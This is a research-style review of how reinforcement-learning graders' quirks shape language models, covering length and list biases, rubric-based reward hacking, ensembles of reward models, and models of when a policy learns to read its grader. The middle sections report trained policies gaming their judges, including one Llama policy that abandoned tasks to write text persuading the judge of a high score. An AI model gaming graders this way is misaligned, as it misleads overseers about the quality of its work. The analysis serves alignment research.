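Some other biases have faded. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) that swapping the order of two answers hardly changes the verdicts of language models from 2026, though it did affect older judges. Length is harder to test, because padding can look either thorough or long-winded. Lukassen and colleagues therefore built some pairs with padding in the worse answer, to catch judges that favour it, and others with padding in the better answer, to catch judges that penalise it. Padding only the worse answer would miss the bias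 of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise length.

The direction of a judge's length bias can depend on how the developers phrase the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two families of small models judge short stories at every stage of their training. When the question was which story was more creative, training made both families favour longer stories more. When it was which story was better, training moved one family further towards longer stories and the other further towards shorter ones.

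A grader's preference for longer or shorter answers can stay constant within one training run but differ in the next. Models trained under different graders may therefore learn opposite habits, and the length of a single answer is weak evidence of how the model came to write it.

Unlike with length, people share much of the graders' preference for formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to compare the same pairs of answers as the reward models. On lists and other structure, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's only about 15% of the time, compared with more than half the time for vague answers and for answers full of jargon. So a habit of writing lists may come partly from a grader quirk and partly from learning what readers want. The lists themselves don't show how much each contributed, or whether the model's reasoning involved a grader, a reader or neither.

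### Penalising the habit

Developers can try to remove a model's habit of writing long answers by penalizing length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward model's score. They did four training runs without the penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

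The penalty shortened the answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170 at the higher strength. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and its confidence became less reliable at predicting whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

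A likely explanation is that hedges like "I'm not entirely sure, but" use up tokens and that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Training can produce this habit without the model reasoning about the grader, because shorter and more confident rollouts get higher advantages. But a model that had worked out that its grader penalised length and rewarded confidence would write the same way. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had gone rather than moved to another feature.

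### Rubrics that reward saying more

A rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, can create a similar habit even if it never mentions length. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the answer met, and all the weights were positive.

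An answer therefore gained points for including something on the list and lost none directly for adding irrelevant material. Even with a reliable checker, training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The criteria that drove the gains were correlated with longer answers that made more claims, but this evidence doesn't establish causation.

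When the checker was weak, the model also collected points it hadn't earned. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three stronger judges to review criteria that the checker had newly begun to credit. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. For example, the weak checker might accept an answer that met one half of a two-part requirement. The mix of such errors barely changed during training, so the model seems to have gained more from the same weaknesses instead of moving on to new ones. A strengthening habit would produce this pattern, but so could a model that understood the checker's weaknesses and kept exploiting the same ones.

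Rubrics make it hard to tell a fixed habit from grader-reading. The model never sees the rubric during training, and each prompt has a different one. The model might guess the rubric's contents each time, or it might have learned to cover everything relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the model the rubric, sampled answers, and compared how likely the same model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as training improved the model, so what it wrote without the rubric became more like what it would have written with it. Guessing the rubric, a habit of thoroughness, and better medical knowledge could each explain this.

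### Winning over the judge

In the strongest apparent counterexample, the trained model's answers contain text addressed to the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. Each smaller judge then served as the only grader for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and the reference judge evaluated the resulting policies on 1,000 new prompts.

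The judges that didn't reason were easy to exploit. Most policies trained with them eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the reference judge fell. Policies trained with the larger reasoning judges scored well with both their own judge and the reference judge. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing the tasks and instead wrote text designed to convince a judge that its answer deserved a high score.

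The researchers inspected more than 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout, with the wording adapted to each request. When they rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn against this strategy, the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons in creative writing, which put it between two much stronger models, Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts, it won 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a related strategy and won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Policies that started from two Qwen models didn't do as well, so the result depends on the starting model.

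Training keeps whatever scores well, so text that seems aimed at a judge can become common without the policy representing a judge. These policies also answer directly, so there is no written reasoning to search for mentions of the judge. The success with GPT-4.1 fits a fixed habit well. Nothing in the policy's input showed that the judge had changed, so it kept writing the same way, and GPT-4.1 happened to share the weakness. A policy that had learned in general what misleads judges would have behaved the same way.

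The timing doesn't settle the matter either. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, and Liu and colleagues infer that the policies had probably discovered an effective strategy by then. The faster rise could reflect a sudden insight, but steady growth could also produce it. If each step multiplies the odds of a behaviour by the same factor, going from 1 rollout in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes about as long as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, but only the second increase would be visible in the average score.

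A policy can also write about grading out of fixed habit, without adapting to its grader. One could test for this by telling the policy that its reader is a person who only wants the task done, and checking whether it still writes about grading. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

### A preference the model could not have guessed

One experiment's design nearly rules out grader-reading. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small language models to write lists of made-up words or decimal numbers. The judge was a copy of the same starting model, either fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal, such as elephants, or instructed to love it. The score measured how probable the list was under the judge model. The lists couldn't contain the animal's name, and the model in training never saw the judge's instructions.

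For comparison, Kim and Choi repeated each run with a judge that preferred a different animal, such as tigers. After 80 steps of GRPO, they measured how probable the two animals' names were in the models' answers to questions about animal preferences. Of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift, always towards the judge's animal. In two of the combinations, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the shift disappeared.

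The judge's preference for an animal affected the scores through incidental features of the lists. Judges favoured made-up words that shared letters with their animal's name, and the choice of animal changed whether they favoured larger or smaller numbers. Rewarding the lists they favoured changed weights that the model also used to answer questions about animals.

The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two names by about 7%. The animal that the models actually named shifted detectably in only two combinations, and the statistical support for those shifts was weak. Kim and Choi didn't detect the effect when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model, so it may matter little when developers use an unrelated judge.

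It is very hard to see how the models could have reasoned their way to this result. Nothing in their prompts pointed to elephants, and even a model that worked out that its judge liked large numbers would have had no reason to start preferring elephants. This conclusion is based on what the models could have known, because an answer that names an elephant looks the same whatever caused it. The same argument doesn't work for length, lists or playful metaphors, because a model that has read about graders could guess that they like those.

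## When quirks differ between graders, when does telling graders apart pay?

A developer may train one model with several graders whose quirks conflict. Suppose grader A adds 0.2 to the score of an answer that ends with a summary and deducts 0.2 from one that doesn't, while grader B does the reverse. Each prompt goes to one of these two graders, and the answers are otherwise equally good.

If each grader scores half of the prompts, a model that always writes a summary gains 0.2 on half of them and loses 0.2 on the other half, so it averages 0. Never writing a summary also averages 0, and so does any mixture of the two. A model that could always tell which grader it faced would earn 0.2 on every prompt.

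That 0.2 is the value of information, which is the expected reward of the best action after seeing a cue, minus the expected reward of the best single action chosen without it. For a cue c and an action a,

V = E_c[max_a E(R | a, c)] − max_a E(R | a)

The cue might be a line in the system prompt or the way a dataset phrases its questions. V is never negative, because a model can always ignore the cue.

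If A grades 90% of the prompts, always writing a summary earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, and perfect knowledge of the grader adds only 0.04. An imperfect cue may add nothing. Following a cue that is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 in either mix, which is 0.12 more than the habit earns in the even mix but less than it earns in the 90% mix. Out of 100 prompts in the 90% mix, B grades 10, and the cue correctly indicates B on 8 of them. A grades 90, and the cue wrongly indicates B on 18 of them. So even when the cue indicates B, the grader is more likely to be A, and writing a summary has the higher expected reward.

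| Commoner grader's share | Best fixed habit earns | Perfect cue adds | 80% cue adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Let b be the size of both the bonus and the penalty, p the more common grader's share, and r the cue's accuracy. The best habit earns b(2p − 1) and following the cue earns b(2r − 1), so the cue adds 2b(r − p) if r is greater than p, and nothing otherwise. With these symmetrical payoffs, a cue helps only if its accuracy exceeds p, because a model that always assumes the more common grader is already right that often.

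If A only added 0.2 to answers with a summary and B only deducted 0.2 from them, leaving the scores of other answers unchanged, every gain from the cue would be half as large, but the threshold would stay the same.

Biologists have derived the same rule for animals. McLinn and Stephens (2006), in *What makes information valuable*, predicted that an animal should follow a signal when the signal's reliability exceeds the certainty of the environment. They tested this on captive blue jays choosing between two stimuli, one of which led to food. A third stimulus signalled the right choice, with a reliability that the experimenters varied. The jays used the signal roughly as predicted, but they were biased towards the option that was usually right and sometimes ignored a signal that would have helped them.

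### When the best answer stays the same

Knowing which grader it faces raises a model's average reward only if the best answer changes from one grader to the other, and graders can differ a great deal without that happening. Suppose summaries don't affect grader C's scores, and C shares the prompts equally with A. Always writing a summary averages 0.1, and knowing the grader wouldn't raise that average, because a summary doesn't lower C's scores. OpenAI's goblins probably arose this way, with one reward favouring creature words and the others roughly neutral. Knowing the grader also adds nothing if both graders reward summaries but one rewards them far more.

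The real reward models that Fein and colleagues tested differed in how they scored length, but all penalised hedging. A model trained under several of them would gain from telling them apart when choosing how long an answer should be, but not when choosing whether to hedge.

The base model under a reward model also shapes its quirks. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In general, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships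 lower. A developer who swaps one grader for another with a different base may therefore unintentionally change which answer scores highest.

### Costs, weak cues and harsh graders

If reading the cue lowers reward by c per rollout, the cue's accuracy must exceed p + c/(2b). With c = 0.03, the value used for the constant quirk, the cue must be right more than 57.5% of the time in the even mix and more than 97.5% of the time in the 90% mix. In McLinn and Stephens's *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, a signal's cost likewise interacts with its reliability and with uncertainty about the right action.

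But a prompt usually contains more than one cue, and weak cues can be useful together. In the 90% mix, a single cue that is right 80% of the time doesn't help. If two independent cues of that quality both point to B, though, the odds are 16 to 9 that B is the grader, so the model should leave the summary out. Doing so only when both cues agree adds about 0.011 per prompt, ignoring any drawbacks of telling the graders apart. The style of a question, the tools on offer and the requested answer format might all carry some information about the grader, although cues from the same dataset are unlikely to be independent.

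The threshold also changes when one grader's penalty is much larger than the other's bonus. Suppose A grades 90% of the prompts and adds 0.2 for a summary, while B grades the rest and deducts a full point for one, and neither adjusts the score when there is no summary. Always writing a summary averages 0.08. Writing one only when a cue that is right 80% of the time points to A averages 0.124, even though always guessing A would be right more often. Telling graders apart can therefore be worthwhile even when one of them is rare, if that grader heavily penalizes the usual habit.

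Telling graders apart is useful only if the model is uncertain about the grader and also gets informative cues about it. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (Fawcett and Frankenhuis, 2015) makes this point about plasticity, the ability of an organism to develop differently in different conditions. Natural selection favours plasticity only if conditions are uncertain and the organism receives informative cues about them. In Oklahoma, for example, where the sex ratio of soapberry bugs varies unpredictably between generations, males adjust how much they guard their mates to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida, where the ratio is more stable, males guard by a fixed amount even when researchers expose them to varying ratios.

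*The Evolutionary Maintenance of Alternative Phenotypes* (Moran, 1992) gives similar conditions for species that can develop into more than one form, including how often each environment occurs, how well each form does in it, and how much flexibility reduces fitness. In a later model of development, *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, no plasticity evolved when one environment was more likely and cues were right only 55% of the time. But fixed development evolved only under a narrow range of conditions in that model.

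### How the updates reward telling graders apart

GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt, so one grader normally scores the whole group. When A grades, rollouts with a summary get positive advantages and the rest get negative ones, and when B grades, the signs are reversed. In the even mix, the updates for and against a general habit of writing summaries cancel across groups, while the updates that teach the model to respond to the cue accumulate.

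A model with two adjustable numbers shows this. Let the log-odds of writing a summary be u + v when the cue points to A and u − v when it points to B, so that u is the general habit and v is the response to the cue. A group graded by A raises the log-odds on its prompt, and a group graded by B lowers them. If every group moves each number by one unit, u changes on average by 2p − 1 per group, with p now A's share, and v changes by 2r − 1. When the cue points to B, the log-odds of a summary therefore change by

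(2p − 1) − (2r − 1) = 2(p − r)

On prompts where the cue points to B, summaries become less common only if r is greater than p, the same threshold as before. With an 80% cue in the 90% mix, early training makes summaries more common even on these prompts.

Once a model has a habit, reading the grader gives a rollout an advantage only when the habit is wrong for that grader. For example, in a group of four rollouts with content worth 0.7, three might add a summary out of habit while the fourth adapts to the grader. With grader A, all four write a summary, score 0.9 and get no advantage. With grader B, the three habitual answers score 0.5 and the adapted one scores 0.9, which gives it an advantage of about +1.73.

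When reading the grader reduces reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change whether training favors reading. In the 90% mix, a perfect reader that loses 0.03 for reading still averages 0.01 more reward per prompt than the habit does. But A grades nine of every ten groups. If the rollouts' rewards are otherwise equal, the division makes the reader's 0.03 loss in each of those groups produce as large an update as its gain in the one group graded by B. The updates therefore discourage reading even though it raises the average score. Some methods avoid this problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, left out the division because it biases training according to question difficulty.

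A model could earn the full value of the information through a cue-triggered habit, without inferring what the grader wants. The number v could be an entry in a lookup table that links a phrase in the prompt to leaving out the summary.

### When the model can't tell which grader it has

Variation between graders is hidden if nothing the model sees before answering indicates which one will score it. The model can then do no better than give the response with the highest average score. If it writes a summary with probability h and grader A's share is p, it receives 0.2(2p − 1)(2h − 1) on average, which is highest at h = 1 whenever A is the more common grader. Given enough training, a 60% share for A is therefore enough to make the model always write a summary. In an even mix, the graders' effects on summaries cancel out on average.

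When a feature varies by degree, as length does, the response with the highest average score may not be any grader's favorite. If A prefers 200 words, B prefers 100, and both deduct points in the same proportion to the square of the difference, the best length for an even mix of the two graders is 150 words.

The comparison with biology is less exact here. Fawcett and Frankenhuis note that, without usable information, natural selection may favour bet-hedging, in which parents produce a mixture of offspring suited to different conditions. Training on average reward doesn't favour a mixture when the choice is simply whether to write a summary, because a model that writes one only some of the time earns no more than the better of always or never writing one.

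Division by the standard deviation also affects hidden mixes. Suppose A grades 75% of the prompts and adds 0.2 for a summary, while B grades the rest and deducts a full point for one. On average, a summary lowers the reward by 0.1. But if the rollouts are otherwise equal, GRPO gives each group's preference the same weight, whatever the size of the bonus or penalty. Since three groups in four favour summaries, training pushes the model towards writing them.

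Something similar happens earlier, when a developer trains a reward model on comparisons by people with different tastes. The reward model's input usually doesn't include who made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that the standard method then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. So the policy that later trains on this reward model faces a single grader with constant quirks.

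### Hiding part of the grading

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of hidden variation in training. The models answered medical and scientific questions, and a single judge, gpt-4o-mini, scored each answer against a rubric. At every step, the researchers removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward. All rollouts of a prompt kept the same criteria so that their scores were comparable.

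They worried that many criteria are generic. A model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the content. To detect such habits, they also had a stronger judge, claude-sonnet-4-6, score the models on benchmarks outside the training data. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, its score was 50.4 with the full rubric and 57.4 with dropout. The gain on medical questions was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1, and one of the smallest models didn't gain at all.

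The argument about average responses implies that dropout shouldn't have changed which answers do best. Yang and colleagues show that, before division by the standard deviation, dropout changes only the scale of the expected advantages. It also adds noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They suggest that this discourages shortcuts but don't claim to have established the mechanism. The continued decline fits this explanation, since noise slows the learning of a habit without removing the reward for it. The experiment varied the criteria but kept the same judge, so that judge's own quirks remained.

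Redundant criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also hide the differences between graders by averaging several graders' scores for each answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), the main study of such ensembles, pretrained the language model T5 at three sizes, with five copies of each size that differed only in their random seed. It then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and size.

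Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on new examples like their training data. Yet two of them from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half of the time. Some quirks therefore differ even between reward models with the same design and preference data.

Averaging reward models removed part of the problem. When the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate runs. In reinforcement learning, ensembles from separate pretraining runs also gave the best trade-off between reward and distance from the original policy.

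The ensemble did not remove the quirks that all its reward models shared. When the policy was trained with the ensemble to be a helpful assistant, the proportion of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of the preferred answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the preference data, and that all the reward models make the same mistake on those answers.

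In Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a short formula describes this limit. Let each judge's error be the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. The average of J judges then has an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

If both parts have a variance of 1, the total variance is 2 for one judge, 1.25 for four, and never less than 1. The judges' disagreement depends only on u, so they can agree closely about an answer they all overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared error. If every judge gives an answer an extra point for the same bad reason, the scores are the same as if the answer were a point better.

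*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that ensembling mitigates reward hacking, with a guaranteed rate of convergence, if the reward models are unbiased. But reward models fine-tuned from the same base may share errors that averaging can't remove.

Current judges often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The study did not include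 a policy trying to exploit the panel.

Training can worsen the problem, because the policy learns to produce whatever the panel overrates. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it with the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to its answer being correct. One evaluator was the model itself, and the other three came from different model families. Accuracy rose at first, but with enough further training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. The model's solutions settled into templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

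When the model was its own evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the collapse by giving the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the prompts before asking whether the solution was correct. They believe this anchored the evaluator's standard of correctness.

The form of the reward may also have helped. Suppose a trick raises the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.98 on ordinary prompts but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.0001 when the evaluator knows the answer. With natural logarithms, the trick gains about 0.085 on 99% of the prompts and loses about 9.2 on the other 1%, a small net loss. So a rare grader can matter in a hidden mix too, if its penalty is large and the training method doesn't scale the penalty down too much.

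### Choosing how to grade

A developer who trains a model with a single grader should expect the grader's quirks to become the model's habits. The model earns no extra reward by telling graders apart, although it may still reason its way to the behavior a quirk rewards before the habit forms. The developer can look for these habits in ordinary outputs and correct the reward.

An advantage of using several graders that the model can identify is that each can specialise, for example in code or medical advice. But if their quirks conflict on similar prompts, the model gets more reward by identifying which grader is scoring it, and may then behave differently for each. The developer would have to test the model under every grader, and might still not know how it behaves when it predicts that none of them is scoring it.

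A hidden mix of graders removes that incentive. The developer can average all the graders' scores on every answer, or draw one grader at random for each group, which is noisier but needs only one grader's scores per answer. To keep the mix hidden, the choice of grader must not depend on the dataset, the system prompt or the answer format, because that would give the model a cue, even if the developer didn't intend one.

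Hiding the graders doesn't address the quirks they share. Evidence from ensembles suggests that a developer would do better to look for graders that make different mistakes than to add more of the same kind. Using graders with different pretraining is a start, and occasionally checking against true answers is better where they exist. A model can still reason about what graders in general tend to like when the mix is hidden, but this reasoning can't score better than a habit that already satisfies the average grader.

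Developers may have good reason to let the model see some differences between graders. If one group of users wants summaries and another doesn't, a single average response serves one of them badly. The developer can state the preference in the prompt, so that the model earns the extra reward by following an instruction instead of guessing who is scoring it.

### Different tasks and changing graders

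A model can earn more reward by telling graders apart only if similar tasks sometimes go to graders that prefer different answers. Variety in the tasks is easily mistaken for variety in the graders. For example, a single grader might reward lists in product comparisons and penalise them in condolence letters, but the model then only needs to recognise the task. The same is true if grader A grades all the coding prompts and grader B all the chat prompts. If A penalises summaries and B rewards them, the model can collect the whole reward by learning to leave summaries out of coding answers and include them in chat answers.

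Graders can also change over time, for example when a developer replaces A with B halfway through training. The model then faces one constant quirk before the change and another after it. A model that recognises B gets more reward than one with a fixed habit, but only until further training reverses that habit. If there is only one change, the model gets no further reward for remembering A's quirk. Fawcett and Frankenhuis describe a parallel in evolution, where populations evolve fixed traits that follow changes in conditions if those changes are slow compared with the length of a generation. Flexibility is an advantage only when conditions fluctuate too fast for fixed traits to follow.

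A 2026 taxonomy describes three outcomes of training a model on changing objectives. The outcome depends on how much skill the objectives share and whether the model can tell them apart. If they share a lot, training produces a generalist, one mechanism that works for all of them. If they conflict and the model can tell them apart, it learns a conditional policy, a set of specialised behaviours with a switch that selects between them. If they conflict and it can't, the result is strategy churn, in which each phase of training partly overwrites the last.

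If a reliable cue shows whether grader A or grader B is scoring a summary, the model would learn a conditional policy, writing for whichever grader the cue indicates. Without a cue, the result depends on how often the graders switch. If they alternate from one prompt to the next, the updates average out and the model settles on the response with the best average score. The model keeps switching between habits only if each grader scores for long enough to build a habit that the next one reverses.

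Critics of the taxonomy therefore proposed the speed of switching as a third factor, and its proponents responded by treating frequent switching as part of the pressure to share machinery. A small experiment supports the critics. Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sets of regression problems that changed during training. Some models kept overwriting memorised solutions to fit the latest problems, while others learned a general method that also worked on past and future ones. The more slowly the problems changed, the more often models kept overwriting instead of learning the general method. One of the researchers said it was still unclear what determines which outcome occurs.

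Another objection was that a conditional policy meets the definition of a generalist, since the switch and the behaviours together work for every objective. The proponents agreed that all three kinds can be described as generalists and can nest inside one another. This overlap matters especially for graders, because a model that works out what the present grader rewards uses one mechanism everywhere, like a generalist, but its answers change with the grader, like a conditional policy's. A table of separate habits, one for each cue, could produce the same answers on every training prompt.

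## Why learn one general way of reading graders instead of a separate habit for each?

Learning a separate habit for each cue can score as well on the training prompts as working out what each grader rewards, so visible differences between graders don't by themselves favour reading the grader. Which of the two approaches a model learns depends largely on how quickly training can build each.

A model with a separate habit for each grader has to learn each one separately. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 episodes (single attempts at a task) equally among the graders. The model then has 1,000 episodes to learn each habit if there are ten graders, but only ten if there are a thousand. In the table below, each habit starts at a strength of 10%, and every episode with the relevant grader raises that habit's log-odds by 0.01.

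| Graders | Episodes with each | Strength of each habit at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11% |

With ten graders, each habit passes 90% after about 440 episodes, and thinking about the grader can add very little after that. With a thousand graders, each grader gets only ten episodes, and the habits have hardly changed when the run ends. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 attempts, so ten episodes is less than one group.

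A model that has learned a separate habit for each grader has none for a new grader, but a model that reads graders may still know what to do. For example, if an unfamiliar prompt asks for the final answer in a box, the model can infer that a program will compare the answer with a key, and so write the answer in its plainest form.

Separate habits can be easier to learn than the number of graders suggests, though. If a thousand graders differ only in whether they reward summaries, and one phrase in the system prompt shows which kind is scoring, the table needs only two entries and the model has 5,000 episodes for each. A neural network also doesn't store its habits as a literal list, so a new prompt that resembles an old one will tend to trigger the old habit. This works if similar prompts go to graders that reward similar things.

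### Meinke's model with many environments

In *Physics of RL*, Meinke extends the competition between reward-seeking and local skill from one environment to many. Each environment has its own reward-seeking skill, local skill and probability of a reward-seeking rollout. Reading the grader counts as reward-seeking here, because the term covers any reasoning about the grading process that the model then acts on, whether it thinks about what the grader will reward or about what will change its weights.

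Learning transfers between environments in three ways. A model that learns to think about the grader more often in one environment also does so somewhat more often in others. Practice at satisfying one grader by thinking about it makes that thinking more effective elsewhere. Local skills can transfer too, as when learning to write good answers to history questions helps with geography. All three effects are stronger between similar environments.

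Meinke first treats a symmetrical case, in which all environments start out alike and affect one another equally. They then change in step, and the equations are the same as for a single environment except that the effective learnabilities rise with the number of environments. If each environment passes a fraction k of its update to every other, and these contributions add up, N environments multiply the speed of learning by

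M = 1 + (N − 1)k

With k = 0.1, a hundred environments speed learning up about elevenfold. With k = 0, they don't speed it up at all.

Because Meinke trains until nothing changes, the final result depends only on the relative speeds of learning. If the tendency to seek reward, the skill at seeking it and the local skills all transferred equally well, extra environments would speed everything up by the same factor without changing the result. Meinke describes two ways variety can help reward-seeking. If the skill transfers very well, enough environments will let reward-seeking win even when it scores no better at first. If the skill and the tendency transfer about equally well, the local skills fall behind both, but this favours reward-seeking only if it already scores higher at the start or its skill is already very quick to learn.

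Extending the summary example can show the size of the effect. Suppose each of N graders has its own recognisable prompts and its own quirk, which gives a bonus of 0.2. Rollouts in which the model reads the grader always collect the bonus, with no penalty for reading. Other rollouts collect it with probability h, which starts at 0.1 for every grader. Reading transfers between graders with k = 0.1. Habits don't transfer, and each is trained only by rollouts that rely on it.

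The log-odds of reading then rise at a rate of 0.2M(1 − h), and those of each habit at a rate of 0.2(1 − p), where p is the share of rollouts that read. Dividing one rate of change by the other gives a simple rule:

share that reads = starting share × (h now / h at the start)^M

The rule holds until the share reaches 100%. If 1% of rollouts read at the start, training until the habits are complete gives these results:

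| Graders | M | Final share of rollouts that read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 8 | 1.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 79% |
| 11 | 2 | nearly 100% |

With 20 graders, the model starts relying mainly on reading the grader when its separate habits are only about half formed. The habits then stop developing because hardly any rollouts use them.

This holds even if every grader has the same constant quirk, as long as the model has to learn the habit separately for each. Variety favours reading here because the model learns the separate habits more slowly relative to learning to read graders. This effect is different from the value of information.

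### Critical diversity

Meinke uses the term "critical diversity" for the number of environments at which reward-seeking starts to dominate, which is eight in the example. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed. When reward-seeking has an initial skill advantage, *Physics of RL* finds that plotting critical diversity against the initial probability of reward-seeking gives a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold drop in that probability therefore multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor.

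Meinke also simulated environments that differed from one another, to see whether the relation depended on perfect symmetry. Each environment was a point in an abstract space, and transfer between two of them depended on how close they were. The simulation drew each environment's learnability and starting skills at random. Meinke tried three arrangements of points, two in four dimensions and one in 100 dimensions, and the lines had similar slopes in all three. Reward-seeking still increased with variety, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

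The direction of the effect is much more certain than the number of environments a rare tendency needs. In the summary example, that number differs greatly between the two growth rules discussed earlier for constant quirks. Under proportional growth, a tendency with a given advantage has its odds multiplied by the same factor however rare it is. Under ordinary gradient ascent on the probabilities, as analysed by Barzdukas and colleagues, a rare tendency also gets smaller updates. The table gives the number of graders at which half of the rollouts read the grader by the time the habits are 99% complete.

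| Starting share that reads | Graders needed, proportional growth | Graders needed, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 18 | about 630 |
| 0.01% | 28 | about 6,300 |

Under the first rule, each tenfold drop adds ten graders. Under the second, it multiplies the number by about ten. A developer who knew that one rollout in 10,000 reads the grader would still not know whether it would take dozens or thousands of graders to make reading common. Meinke warns against taking the model's details too seriously, and values it mainly for suggesting hypotheses and quantities to measure.

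### What the model assumes

Meinke deliberately makes several crude assumptions. Every rollout either seeks reward or doesn't, the tendency to seek reward in each environment is a single number, and effects from different environments add up. As with a single environment, both approaches can reach a perfect score, and improvement in one doesn't improve the other.

The model also trains on all environments in parallel, whereas developers often move from easier tasks to harder ones. Meinke experimented a little with ordering tasks this way and found qualitatively similar results.

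The most important assumption is that the skills competing with reading the grader are local, and this may be wrong. One commenter on the essay considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalises across environments, but rejected the idea because arithmetic probably generalises very well and isn't reward-seeking. Another commenter replied that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want are like arithmetic in this way.

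The result can change completely if habits also transfer. In the summary example, if they transfer half as well as reading does (k = 0.05), the share of rollouts that end up reading with ten graders drops from 79% to 20%. With a hundred graders it is still only 68%. If only 0.1% of rollouts read at the start, the final share never exceeds 10%, however many graders the developer adds, so there is no critical diversity. If habits transfer as well as reading does, the number of graders makes no difference, and if they transfer better, adding graders makes reading less common.

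Conflict between graders, by contrast, slows the learning of separate habits. If two graders with similar prompts have opposite quirks, learning a habit for one makes the wrong behaviour more likely under the other, which is called negative transfer. A thousand graders with conflicting preferences should therefore favour a general way of reading graders more than a thousand that mostly agree.

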